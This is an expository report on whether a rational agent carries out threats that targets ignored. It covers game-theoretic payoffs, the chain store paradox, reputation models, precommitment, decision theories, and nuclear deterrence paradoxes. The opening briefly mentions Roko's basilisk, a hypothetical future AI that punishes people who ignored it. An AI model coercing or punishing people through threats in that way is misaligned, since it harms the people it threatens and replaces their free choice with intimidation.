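# Whether a rational agent carries out threats against people who ignore them

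## What a threat is, and how judging an act differs from judging a policy

A threat is an announcement by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another party, the target, unless the target does what the threatener wants. Threats occur in wage bargaining, crime, law enforcement and war. Economists, philosophers and decision theorists have mostly studied how they succeed. This report is about whether a perfectly rational threatener would carry out a threat after the target has refused, if doing so would also harm the threatener.

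A threat aims to change the target's choice. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat can't change that choice, and the threatener loses something and gains nothing, so going ahead seems irrational. But a threatener known to reason this way would frighten nobody, because targets could foresee that refusal would go unpunished. Someone known to always carry out threats might gain much more. It is at least odd to call a way of choosing perfectly rational if people who choose in some other way predictably end up better off. Nuclear deterrence raises this problem on the largest scale, and it also underlies Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who ignored it.

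"Rational" here means good at serving one's own aims, whatever they are. The word doesn't imply moral approval, since a kidnapper can be rational. It also doesn't imply selfishness or a cool temper. A person who wants above all to see his enemies suffer may serve his aims very well by harming them, even at a loss to himself.

### Threats, warnings and bluffs

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished two kinds of statement that people call threats. A country that threatens to fight if attacked, or a shop that threatens to cut its prices if a competitor does, only tells the other side about incentives it already has. A driver who threatens to bump any car that does not yield, or a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour, would have no reason to take the threatened action for its own sake, before or after the other side refuses. In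 these cases, Schelling wrote, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end".

Schelling (1980), in *Strategy of Conflict*, proposed calling an announcement a "warning" if the speaker would want to carry it out anyway, and a "threat" if the speaker would plainly prefer not to when the time came. Telling a trespasser "I'll call the police" is a warning, since most landowners would want to call them anyway, whereas "I'll shoot" is a threat. A warning can help both sides, because the hearer learns something true and may avoid an outcome that neither wants. Carrying out a warning raises no puzzle about rationality, since the speaker is doing what he would have wanted to do anyway.

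A bluff is a threat that the threatener would not carry out. Until the target refuses, a bluff and a sincere threat can sound the same, so the target has to judge from other evidence. A credible threat is one that the target has good reason to believe the threatener would carry out. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are persuasive on their own, others have to be made persuasive, and a few will look like bluffs whatever the speaker does. A bluff also differs from a false warning, which is about a danger the speaker does not control. The philosopher Scott Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be a worse wrong than a false warning, and wrong in a different way.

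Philosophers have mostly approached threats through the idea of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* sets out Robert Nozick's influential 1969 analysis. On that analysis, one person coerces another only if he communicates a credible claim that a certain action will bring unwelcome consequences, and the other then refrains from the action, partly to avoid them. A target who ignores the threat has therefore faced only attempted coercion. (Philosophers also dispute the baseline for judging whether a proposal leaves someone worse off, and so whether it is a threat or an offer.) Nozick's conditions concern the target's decision. They don't address whether the threatener has any reason to do the harm once the target has refused.

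### A game with four outcomes

Suppose the threatener demands a payment. The target pays or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener either punishes the target or does nothing. The table gives the value of each outcome to each party, measured by that party's own aims. The game is made up for illustration, with values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
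| Threat, and the target pays | 10 | −10 |
| Threat, refusal, punishment | −2 | −50 |
| Threat, refusal, no punishment | 0 | 0 |

A target who pays loses 10, while one who refuses loses 50 if punished and nothing otherwise. A target who cares only about these numbers therefore pays whenever the chance of punishment after refusing is above one in five. This assumes that paying guarantees safety. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), the economist Roger Myerson points out that a threat's deterrent value depends on the probability of punishment after bad behaviour minus the probability of punishment after good behaviour. In this game, that difference has to exceed one fifth for the target to pay. A target who expects a 90 per cent chance of punishment after refusing and an 80 per cent chance after paying does better to refuse.

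Now suppose the target has refused. Punishing gives the threatener −2 and letting the matter drop gives 0, so the threatener does better not to punish. This is act-level evaluation, which means judging a choice by what it brings about from that moment on, given everything the agent then knows. The 10 that the threatener hoped for does not count, because neither option can now produce it.

A target who knows the payoffs and knows that the threatener chooses this way can predict that he won't punish a refusal. The target therefore refuses, and the threatener gains nothing. An act-level threatener can still gain from targets who misjudge him, but only by bluffing.

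### Changing the payoffs beforehand

One solution is precommitment, a step taken in advance that fixes or constrains a later choice. In Schelling's examples, a threatener can remove the option of backing down, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. He can also hand the decision to somebody with a motive to punish, or make backing down more painful than punishing, for instance by arranging to look like a coward in public if he backs down.

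The last method works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the threatener deposits a sum with a third party and loses it if he fails to punish a refuser. If the sum is worth 1, letting the matter drop gives him −1, which is still better than the −2 he gets from punishing, and the target can see this. The deposit must be worth more than 2 to persuade the target. Schelling ran the same calculation on several games of his own and found that when only one size of penalty is available, it may be large enough to bind one player but too small to bind the other. The second player then cannot threaten at all, but "only through the paradox" that he cannot arrange a bad enough fate for himself.

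Once a deposit of 3 is in place, punishing gives −2 and relenting gives −3, so punishing is the better choice when the act is judged on its own. It is therefore not puzzling that a rational agent would punish. Schelling remarked that if the commitment comes before the announcement, the announcement is in effect a warning.

Changing the threatener's aims has the same effect as changing his circumstances. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that a person with enough pride would rather drag a blackmailer down with him than pay, so refusing is the best act for him. Similarly, if hurting a refuser is worth 5 to a vengeful threatener, the outcome with punishment is worth 3 instead of −2, and he punishes because he likes the result. A story in which a rational agent carries out a threat may therefore depend on spite or an earlier deposit that it doesn't mention.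 The hard case is an agent with neither, for whom, after a refusal, punishing really is worth −2 and not punishing is worth 0.

### Judging the policy

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it might face. Two examples are "threaten, and punish anyone who refuses" and "threaten, and never punish". In policy-level evaluation, we judge a choice by how well the whole policy containing it does, including the policy's effect on what other people expect.

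Imagine a threatener who faces many targets. Let *p*₁ be the share who pay if refusers really are punished, and *p*₀ the share who pay if they are not. The punishing policy collects 10 from each payer and spends 2 on each refuser, so its average return per target is

10*p*₁ − 2(1 − *p*₁).

The bluffing policy collects 10 from each payer and spends nothing, so its average return is 10*p*₀. Punishing is the better policy only if

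10(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > 2(1 − *p*₁).

The left side is the extra payment that real punishment brings in, and the right side is the cost of punishing the people who refuse. If nobody pays a known bluffer, *p*₀ is zero and the condition reduces to *p*₁ > 1/6. A threatener who never means to punish then earns nothing, while one who always punishes refusal profits if more than one target in six pays. The same formulas hold for a single target if *p*₁ and *p*₀ are probabilities.

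| Share paying a real punisher (*p*₁) | Share paying a bluffer (*p*₀) | Return from punishing | Return from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 60% | 5.2 | 6 |
| 95% | 90% | 9.4 | 9 |

In the fourth row, sixty per cent of targets pay, but punishing the others is a waste because the same sixty per cent would have paid a bluffer. Whenever *p*₁ equals *p*₀, the left side of the inequality is zero, and real punishment gains the threatener nothing. A frightening reputation does not justify carrying out threats if targets would be just as afraid without the punishments.

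That dependence requires the targets to have accurate information about the policy before they choose. They might know how the threatener treated people who refused earlier, watch him make the deposit, or be able to predict what he will do. A resolve to punish cannot raise *p*₁ above *p*₀ if it is private and leaves no detectable trace, or if it is open but the target never hears of it. Schelling noted that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home.

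The target's loss of 50 is not in the inequality. It matters only through its effect on *p*₁, since people who fear a larger loss are more willing to pay. This bears on an old idea, which Schelling attributed to the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling rejected it because a threat to smash someone's old car with your own new one may work very well if it is believed, even though the new car is worth more. If every target gives in, *p*₁ is 1 and the right side of the inequality is zero. The threatener's loss from punishing then makes no difference, because the threatener never has to punish anyone.

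When some targets refuse, it matters how much the threatener loses by punishing them. If that loss rises from 2 to 90 and everything else stays the same, with *p*₀ at zero, the punishing policy is worthwhile only if more than 90 per cent of targets give in. Schelling conceded something close to this. If the other side might err or misread the threatener's payoffs, anyone considering a commitment must allow for the chance that even a fully binding threat will be ignored. Real targets may also be obstinate, already committed to refusing, or unconvinced by the threat. Without some such failure, nobody would ignore a credible threat that was large enough, and the question of whether to carry it out would not arise.

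### Where the two ways of judging part

In the second row of the table, half the targets pay and the punishing policy returns 4 on average. When a target refuses, the threatener can punish and lose 2, or make an exception and lose nothing immediately. If later targets will hear about the exception and stop paying, act-level evaluation counts all those lost payments as consequences of the exception, however far in the future they occur. The two ways of judging give different answers only when punishing this refuser would change nothing of value afterwards, for example because this is the last target or because no one will ever find out. Act-level evaluation then favours the exception, while policy-level evaluation favours punishment, provided the policy of punishing even in such cases was what induced people to pay.

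Both calculations are arithmetically correct and use the same payoffs and aims. One compares two acts open to the threatener now, and the other compares two policies, one of which would have led to fewer refusals.

Robert Aumann's *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality* presents a version of this distinction familiar to economists. Aumann proposes that people tend to follow rules that serve them well across many similar situations, and so sometimes act against their interest in a particular one. This resembles the contrast in moral philosophy between judging each act by its consequences and judging the general rule behind it. But Aumann meant to explain the behavior of ordinary people, who learn habits and cannot calculate afresh every time. A perfectly rational agent could spot the exceptional case without effort, so the usefulness of habits does not settle whether it should make the exception.

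In decision theory, the disagreement is about what an agent should hold fixed when it compares its options, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor is an agent that forecasts choices reliably and acts on its forecasts. The predictor in this problem has been right 99 per cent of the time, and it put the million in if and only if it expected the chooser to take only the opaque box. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. The contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so a CDT agent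 takes both. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that the million is there, which makes that choice worth $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both, so an EDT agent takes only the opaque box.

CDT and EDT both judge a single act given what the agent has already observed. MacDermott and colleagues show that if both boxes are transparent, EDT joins CDT in favouring taking both, because the chooser can see whether the million is there and the choice is no longer evidence about it. A threatener whose target has just refused to pay is in much the same position. Punishing the target cannot cause it to have paid, and it provides no new evidence about whether the target paid, because the threatener already knows. If nothing else is at stake, CDT and EDT both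 favour not carrying out the threat.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) judge policies rather than individual acts. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that an FDT agent facing an accurate predictor makes the decisions it would have wanted to precommit to.

Schwarz, who thinks FDT is mistaken, replies by judging the target's act rather than the target's policy. Suppose a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks the person should obviously pay. Known refusers may attract less blackmail, but this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that this is not much of an argument against someone who disagrees, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

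Schwarz does make a different point, about what it means for one kind of agent to do better than another. When two people face the same blackmailer, the one who pays does better, but over a whole lifetime a known refuser may do better because blackmailers leave him alone. An engineer building an agent to prosper over its lifetime would care about this second comparison. Schwarz accepts that the comparison makes sense, but the engineer's choice depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might punish whoever follows the engineer's favourite rule. In the threat game, the best choice also depends on the surroundings, though on a smaller scale. If half the targets give in to a real punisher and none give in to a bluffer, an engineer would build the punisher. If only one in ten gives in to the punisher, it loses 0.8 per target, and the engineer would do better to build an agent that never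 punishes.

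## The chain store that threatens its rivals

In the threat game, the share of targets who give in was assumed. Game theorists try to derive it by asking what a rational target would expect a rational threatener to do. Their standard example comes from *The chain store paradox* (Selten 1974), a working paper by the German economist Reinhard Selten that is usually cited in its 1978 journal version. It describes a chain store with a branch in each of twenty towns. In each town, one local rival has enough money to open a competing shop. The rivals decide in turn, and everyone sees each decision and the store's response before the next rival chooses.

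If a rival stays out, nothing changes in that town. If he enters, the store can share the market with him or start a price war. The table gives the profits in a single town.

| What happens in the town | Store | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The rival enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

A rival who stays out gets 1, which is what his money would earn elsewhere. The store wants only the largest total over all twenty towns. It would like to threaten every rival with a price war, because it earns 3 more in a town when the rival stays out than when he enters and they share the market. But once a rival has ignored the threat and opened his shop, a price war costs the store 2 in that town.

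### Reasoning back from the last town

Backward induction means working out what a rational player would do at the last decision in a game, then using that answer to work out the decision before it. In the twentieth town, the store has no later rivals to deter. If the rival enters, the store gets 2 from sharing and 0 from fighting, so it shares. The rival can foresee this, so he enters.

A price war in the nineteenth town can't scare off the twentieth rival, who will enter whatever happens. Fighting would lose the store 2 and gain it nothing, so the store shares again, and the nineteenth rival enters. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first. All twenty rivals enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40.

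The concept of a Nash equilibrium helps show what the argument excludes. In game theory, a strategy, or policy, is a complete plan for every situation a player might meet. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only his own. A game with one town has two relevant equilibria. In one, the rival enters and the store shares. In the other, the store plans to fight any entry and the rival stays out. The rival has no reason to enter, since he would get 0 instead of 1. The store has no reason to change its plan either, because planning to fight doesn't lower its payoff as long as nobody enters.

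Subgame perfection is a stricter test. A subgame is what remains of the game from some decision point onwards, and the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare describes this as requiring players to choose rationally even at decision points they might never face. The plan to fight fails because a store that actually faced an entrant would rather share and get 2 than fight and get 0. The only equilibrium that passes is entry followed by sharing. Subgame perfection thus rules out threats that nobody would carry out. It applies act-level evaluation to each part of a policy separately, so a policy fails if it contains one act that the agent would not choose when the time came, however much the policy earns in total.

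Selten accepted the logic but disliked the result. If the store resolves to fight any entry in the first seventeen towns and share in the last three, and its rivals believe this, it earns 5 in each of the first seventeen and 2 in each of the others, for a total of 91. Selten called this approach deterrence theory. In a passage quoted in Kaneko and Ishikawa's *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (2023), he wrote that he would follow it himself if he had to play the store. He had the impression that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

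Selten's own explanation was that human rationality is limited, and that people who understand the rational solution don't necessarily act on it. Kaneko and Ishikawa give a similar explanation. Backward induction assumes that players ignore the past and consider only future payoffs. They relax this assumption for players who have trouble comparing payoffs and so tend to keep doing what they did before. Players with enough cognitive ability still behave as backward induction predicts. Neither explanation gives a perfectly rational store a reason to fight.

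Another difficulty is what the rivals should learn from experience. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) supposes that the first seven rivals trust the induction, enter, and meet seven price wars. If the eighth through sixteenth rivals then stay out, the store will have earned 45 by the end of the sixteenth town, already more than the 40 it would get by sharing in every town, so the price wars look more like an investment than madness. Yet in the strict version of the game, the eighth rival should still expect the store to share.

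The strict version has this odd feature because it assumes that the store's payoffs and rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that under this assumption rivals remain confident that the store will respond peacefully to the next entry, however many price wars they have observed. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had proposed that players should instead assign probabilities to one another's later choices. Once rivals are even slightly unsure about the store, they can learn something from its past behaviour.

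### A reputation for fighting

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) made the rivals slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. The store is probably ordinary, with the payoffs in the table, but there is a chance *p* that it is a committed fighter, which does better by fighting than by sharing even in a single town, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. Only the store knows which it is, so the rivals have to judge from what it does. If it ever shares a market, they conclude that it is ordinary, and every rival after that enters.

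An ordinary store may therefore fight to pass for a committed fighter. How well this works depends on how many towns are left. In the last town an ordinary store has no reason to pretend, so a rival who enters faces a price war only if the store really is a committed fighter. Entering earns him 2(1 − *p*) on average and staying out earns him 1, so he stays out if *p* is above 1/2.

The next-to-last rival has to allow for an ordinary store pretending to be one that always fights. If *p* is below 1/2, an ordinary store can't fight him every time, because the last rival would then learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway. In equilibrium, the ordinary store fights just often enough that a price war raises the rivals' estimate to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the total chance of a price war must then be *p* divided by 1/2, or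 2*p*. The next-to-last rival stays out if 2*p* is above 1/2, that is, if *p* is above 1/4.

Repeating the step for earlier towns halves the threshold each time. With *n* towns left, counting the present one, a rival stays out if

*p* > (1/2)ⁿ.

In general, Kreps and Wilson's threshold is *bⁿ*, where *b* measures how tempting entry is. This measure is the rival's gain from a peaceful entry over staying out, divided by the difference between its payoffs from a peaceful entry and a price war. With Selten's payoffs, *b* is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or 1/2.

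Suppose the rivals begin by thinking there is a one in ten chance that the store is a committed fighter. One tenth is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8, so a rival stays out if at least four towns are left and enters if only three are. The first seventeen of Selten's twenty rivals therefore stay out. Kreps and Wilson trace the same case, with *b* at 1/2, and also find that the first entry comes in the third town from the end.

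| Towns left, counting this one | The rival stays out if *p* is above | Chance that an ordinary store would fight an entry | What the rival does if *p* is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/32 or less | Certain | Stays out |
| 4 | 1/16 | 7/9 | Stays out |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | Enters |

With three towns left, the eighteenth rival faces a 40 per cent chance of a price war (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/3), so entering is worth 1.2 to him and staying out is worth 1. If he enters and the store shares, both remaining rivals enter too. If the store fights, the estimate rises to 1/4, and the nineteenth rival, who is now indifferent, stays out two times in three. For an ordinary store, that is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, which equals what it lost in the price war. Over all twenty towns, an ordinary store can expect 91, the same amount predicted by deterrence theory.

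Much smaller doubts have nearly the same effect in a long game. Kreps and Wilson calculate that if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is committed to fighting, rivals still stay out whenever more than ten towns are left. They also report Paul Milgrom's observation that every rival may know the store is ordinary and still have reason to fear it, as long as each is unsure whether the others know, because the store then still has reason to appear committed.

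Milgrom and Roberts reached similar results by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, fighting always reduces the store's profit in a single market, but the rivals think it slightly possible that the store follows a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing. Some rivals have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were certain of a price war. An ordinary store that meets one of these early in the game fights, because sharing would encourage others to enter. In the Kreps and Wilson example, by contrast, the threat deters every rival in the first seventeen towns, so the store never has to carry it out there.

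In these models, a store that fights an early entrant is rationally carrying out an ignored threat at an immediate cost. It gives up 2 now only to protect profits in later towns. Act-level evaluation already counts those profits, so no new theory of rationality is needed. In the last town, there are no later profits to protect, so an ordinary store always shares, however many price wars it has fought.

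Even with many towns to come, a price war may not be worth its cost if the store discounts the future, so that each town's profit counts for less than the one before. Under Kreps and Wilson's condition, an ordinary store with Selten's payoffs gives in at the first entry if it values profit in the next town at less than two fifths of profit in this one. If there is no last town, backward induction has no starting point, and Milgrom and Roberts show that a credible threat to fight is then one of many equilibria.

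Targets can build reputations as well. Kreps and Wilson analyse a store that faces a single rival many times, when the rival might also be a tough type who profits from entering even if the store fights. An ordinary rival then has a reason to keep entering, to convince the store that price wars won't stop him. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, and both lose money in the meantime. So a target who ignores a threat may be accepting losses now to make the other side give in later, and in this game an ordinary store doesn't fight for ever.

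It is harder to establish whether real companies behave this way. Milgrom and Roberts mention early twentieth-century government studies in the United States and Britain that found many cases of shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. They concede that it is difficult to tell whether the lines meant to deter later entrants. A company might also cut prices simply to drive out the competitor it already has.

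### Giving up the power to back down

A precommitment can make an ordinary store fight in the last town, even though a reputation can't. Schelling, whose deposits and speeding drivers were early examples, traced the idea to graduate school. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he realised "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself" while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

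His best-known image is of burning bridges. An army that has destroyed the only bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this has good reason to expect a fight. The army gains by limiting its own options. A lecture outline, *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, also lists giving up the initiative, so that the other side has to make the next move.

The chain store could bind itself too. It might sign contracts with customers that oblige it to undercut any new local shop, leaving it no legal way to share the market. Or it might hand over pricing in each town to a manager who earns a bonus for driving competitors out and nothing for profit. The manager would then fight any rival who enters, because he earns more by doing so. In either case, a rival who knows about the arrangement expects 0 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it stays out. This works in the twentieth town as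 well as in the first, even if everyone knows that the store is ordinary.

If a rival enters anyway, perhaps by mistake, the price war goes ahead and the store loses 2. By then the store has no decision to make, because either the contract leaves it no alternative or the manager decides. The store made its decision earlier, when it signed the contract or hired him, and it could then expect that step to keep rivals out. A rational agent can take such a step on act-level grounds, just as it might buy a lock.

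Deciding in advance to fight is not enough, though Trockel's version of the chain store game might suggest otherwise. He lets the store choose its response before the rival has decided whether to enter, without telling the rival what it chose. Fighting can then be part of an equilibrium that passes a test much like subgame perfection, since a store that expects the rival to stay out loses nothing by choosing to fight. Trockel argues that the new order of moves describes the same decision, because the response matters only if the rival enters. But the new order acts as a commitment device, because it removes the store's chance, present in Selten's story, to revise its choice after the rival enters. A store with only a private resolution would have to decide again when the rival opened his shop, and sharing would still be worth 2 more than fighting.

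### A taste for revenge

Many people punish others even when it leaves them worse off, they have no reputation to protect, and nothing binds them to do it. Economists have studied this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as suggested, and if he rejects it, both get nothing. If the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $2, a responder who rejects the offer gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer.

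If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, and the proposer, reasoning by backward induction, would offer the smallest amount possible. Experimental subjects behave differently. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent of the money, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the share offered or the total sum was larger.

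Those rejections resemble the execution of an ignored threat. The responder hasn't announced a threat, but proposers generally know that a stingy offer may anger someone, and a proposer who makes one anyway takes that risk. By the time the responder decides, he can't change the offer, and in a single anonymous game he can't expect better offers later, so in monetary terms he only loses by rejecting it.

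The responder may care about more than the money. If he values depriving an unfair proposer of $8 more than he values receiving $2, rejecting the offer is the better choice under act-level evaluation. Because rejecting it gets him something he wants, his threat would be a warning in Schelling's terms.

The experiments don't prove that rejections come from such a preference. Aumann's proposal, that people follow rules which usually serve them well, would fit many of the same results. Someone who has learned never to let others take advantage of him may turn down $2 without considering whether anyone will find out. The averages alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, or show why proposers offered as much as 40 per cent. Some may have feared rejection, and others may have wanted to be fair. Under both explanations, the person who punishes differs from an agent who wants only the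 money and calculates perfectly.

A known taste for revenge can protect the person who has it. Schwarz observes that FDT agents rarely face blackmail, and that the same is true of CDT agents "with a vengeful streak". In his example, a blackmailer who expects his victim to expose them both out of spite has no reason to make the demand. The victim still chooses each act for its causal effects, but revenge is one of his aims. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved the problem this way, by giving people pride and concern for others instead of a different decision theory. For a world like ours, he would design an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to other people.

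The same change of aims would help an agent that makes threats. A chain store that enjoyed price wars enough would be a committed fighter in Kreps and Wilson's sense, and rivals who knew this would stay out of every town, including the last. In their model, an ordinary store can frighten rivals with a few costly price wars only because the rivals think it might enjoy fighting them. The model therefore depends on rivals suspecting a desire for revenge, or something like it, even when the store has none.

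A taste for revenge can also lose the store money. If a rival doesn't know about it and enters, the store fights and loses 2 in profit. The store gets the revenge it wanted, but its owner, who wanted only profit, has no reason to be satisfied. An owner who could choose the store's aims in advance would have to weigh such losses against the benefit of deterring other rivals. The engineer faced the same tradeoff, but in choosing a decision theory rather than aims.

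### One town, and no one watching

A simpler case has none of these features. There is one town and one rival, and nobody else will ever learn what happens there. The store has signed no contract and has not delegated the decision to anyone. It wants profit and takes no pleasure in a price war, and the rival knows this. He ignores the threat and opens his shop.

Under standard game theory, the store should share the market because it earns 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so the rival was right to enter. None of the ways of making a price war rational applies here, because each either gives the store something to gain from fighting or removes its choice.

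Someone who prefers policy-level evaluation can correctly object that the store would have earned 5 if it had been sure to fight and the rival had known this. But this store has no record, contract or temper that would make the rival expect a price war. He would have to know directly how the store makes decisions, and that it would fight even at a loss. The objection also has to address the fact that he has already entered, so the store can no longer earn 5.

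A shopkeeper in this position loses little by giving in. The position is also rare in business, where there is usually another competitor to deter or a trade newspaper to report what happened. It is easier to imagine a government in this position after an attack, deciding whether to carry out the nuclear retaliation it threatened.

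## Nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Kroon recounts in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that an influential school of strategists in the 1950s conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational. A government that has just suffered a full-scale attack is thus in much the same position as the chain store after its only rival has opened his shop. Philosophers have concentrated on the government's earlier decision about whether to form a real intention to retaliate.

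In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a superpower whose only reliable protection against a rival is the threat of nuclear retaliation. The threat will probably work if the government means it, but a bluff probably won't, because the rival would discover it through leaks or spies. If the rival nevertheless destroyed the country in a surprise attack, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, delay the world's economic recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to end the human race.

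Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it believes, reasonably and correctly, that:

- it probably can't prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence unless it really intends to respond by harming innocent people;
- this intention would very likely prevent the offence;
- the offence and the response would both do very great harm, in roughly equal amounts, or the response would do less;
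- if the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to respond in that way.

Kavka used the last condition to derive moral paradoxes, such as that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. A paradox about rationality requires the reasons against retaliating to come from the agent's own aims. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) therefore gives the government only one relevant aim, to minimize the total harm to everyone. Intending to retaliate serves that aim by making an attack unlikely, but retaliating after an attack only adds to the harm.

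Three claims about this government each look true, but they can't all be true together:

1. It is rational for the government to form the intention to retaliate, because that is the best way to prevent an attack.
2. It is rational to form an intention only if it would be rational to act on it.
3. It would be irrational for the government to retaliate after an attack, because that would only add to the harm it wants to avoid.

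The reasons for intending to do something are usually the same as the reasons for doing it. A person who intends to see a dentist, for example, wants the treatment. A deterrent intention, however, can be useful even if the agent never acts on it, because the rival's belief in it may prevent the attack that would call for retaliation. Kavka observes that an intention is the end of one action, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. In a special deterrent situation, the agent has excellent reasons to form the intention but none to carry it out.

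Kavka thinks a rational agent can't form the intention to retaliate just by pledging to do so, which would only be an attempt to form it. To intend something rationally, an agent has to be disposed to do it because of the reasons it sees for doing it, and here it sees conclusive reasons against. It could instead hand control of the weapons to people eager to punish an attack, or to an automatic machine. It could also try to change its own character, for instance through a programme of re-education, until it became willing to retaliate. On Kavka's view, the intention may be well worth having, but a fully rational agent can't have it without first becoming less rational or acquiring different values.

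### The toxin puzzle

Kavka later made the same point about intentions with an example that doesn't involve war. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) reproduces the thought experiment, which Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. The billionaire will pay him a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. He doesn't have to drink it. If he has the intention at midnight, the money will be in his account hours before he is due to drink the toxin.

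Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, and here even the illness seems avoidable. But the man knows that by tomorrow afternoon he will either have the money or not, and that drinking from the vial can't change this. He will then have a strong reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If he expects to act on his reasons, he expects not to drink, so he can't honestly intend to. Telling himself "I shall drink it" doesn't give him the intention, just as a bribe couldn't make him believe that the moon is square.

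MacIntosh considers a case in which the billionaire pays a million dollars for the act of drinking the toxin immediately. He sees no difficulty in intending to do that, because the reward is a reason to drink. He compares this with pressing a button that starts an automatic retaliation machine. A government that wants to minimise harm can rationally press the button, because doing so makes an attack less likely. It can't give the same reason for launching missiles after an attack. Setting up the machine is a precommitment, so it avoids the puzzle, which is about an agent that keeps its freedom to decide and tries to deter its enemy by intention alone.

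### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

In his 1984 paper *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it could be rational to retaliate after deterrence has failed. He started from the ordinary idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Gauthier applied this test to the intention to retaliate and used the result to decide whether retaliation itself is rational.

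The test gives a condition on two probabilities. Let *q* be the chance of an attack if the government doesn't intend to retaliate, and *p* the chance if it does. Let *A* be the harm done by an attack and *R* the further harm done by retaliation. Without the intention, the expected harm is *qA*. With it, the expected harm is *p*(*A* + *R*), since a government that keeps to its intention will retaliate if an attack comes. Forming the intention is therefore better if

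(*q* − *p*)*A* > *pR*.

The left side is the harm that the intention is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected harm from having to carry it out. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between punishing and bluffing in the threat game. If retaliation would do as much harm as the attack, the intention reduces expected harm only if it cuts the risk of attack by more than half. The table uses made-up numbers for illustration, with *A* and *R* both set to 100.

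| Chance of attack without the intention | Chance of attack with it | Expected harm without it | Expected harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 20 | 4 |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 4% | 3% | 4 | 6 |

In the first row, forming the intention is the better choice because it reduces the expected harm from 20 to 4. In the last row, the intention increases the expected harm, because the small reduction in the risk of an attack doesn't make up for the chance of a second catastrophe.

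Suppose that the first row describes the situation and the unlikely attack comes. Retaliating brings the total harm to 200, and holding back leaves it at 100. Gauthier held that the government should retaliate. As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument, nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, but the government can intend to retaliate and is rationally required to intend it, so retaliating must be rational. Gauthier thus gave up the claim that an act is irrational if it only adds to the harm the agent wants to avoid.

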